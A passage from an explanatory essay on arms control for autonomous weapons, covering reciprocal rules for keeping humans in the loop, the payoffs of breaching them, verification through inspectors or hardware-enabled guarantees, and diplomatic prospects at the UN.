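None of this removes the pressure from a foreign rival. A reciprocal rule might, because each side would keep people involved only as long as the other did. If one side broke the rule, its rival would punish it by automating too. In the two-rival example, both sides would then get 50 points instead of 52 in every later round.

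At m = 1, a breach gains 0.6 points, so losing 2 points in one later round is enough to make it unprofitable if future points count about as much as present ones. At m = 10, the gain is 22.1 points, and it takes more than 11 such rounds to outweigh it. Each round in which the breach goes unnoticed adds another 22.1 points. A government that expects to win a war in its first hours may not care about later rounds. Reciprocity is therefore more promising for long rivalries in which leads are small and breaches come to light quickly.

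Coe and Vaynman suggest making breaches easier to detect through better remote sensing, or through a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must trust the inspector, and that trust failed in Iraq, where the United States reportedly used the UN inspection body to gather intelligence.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that might let a state prove facts about how its drones make decisions. Ideally, such a chip would show that a drone had waited for approval without revealing how it recognised the target. The proposal is speculative, and either side could switch off the verification at any time. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could do the same if the other switched it off.

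Common rules have wide diplomatic support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to an ICRC statement reported by Anews. But an agreement among willing states cannot remove the competitive pressure on their armies if the rival they fear does not join.

Political change might make such a rival willing to negotiate. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If she is right, it would help to draft a modest agreement in advance, perhaps one that only limits where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.
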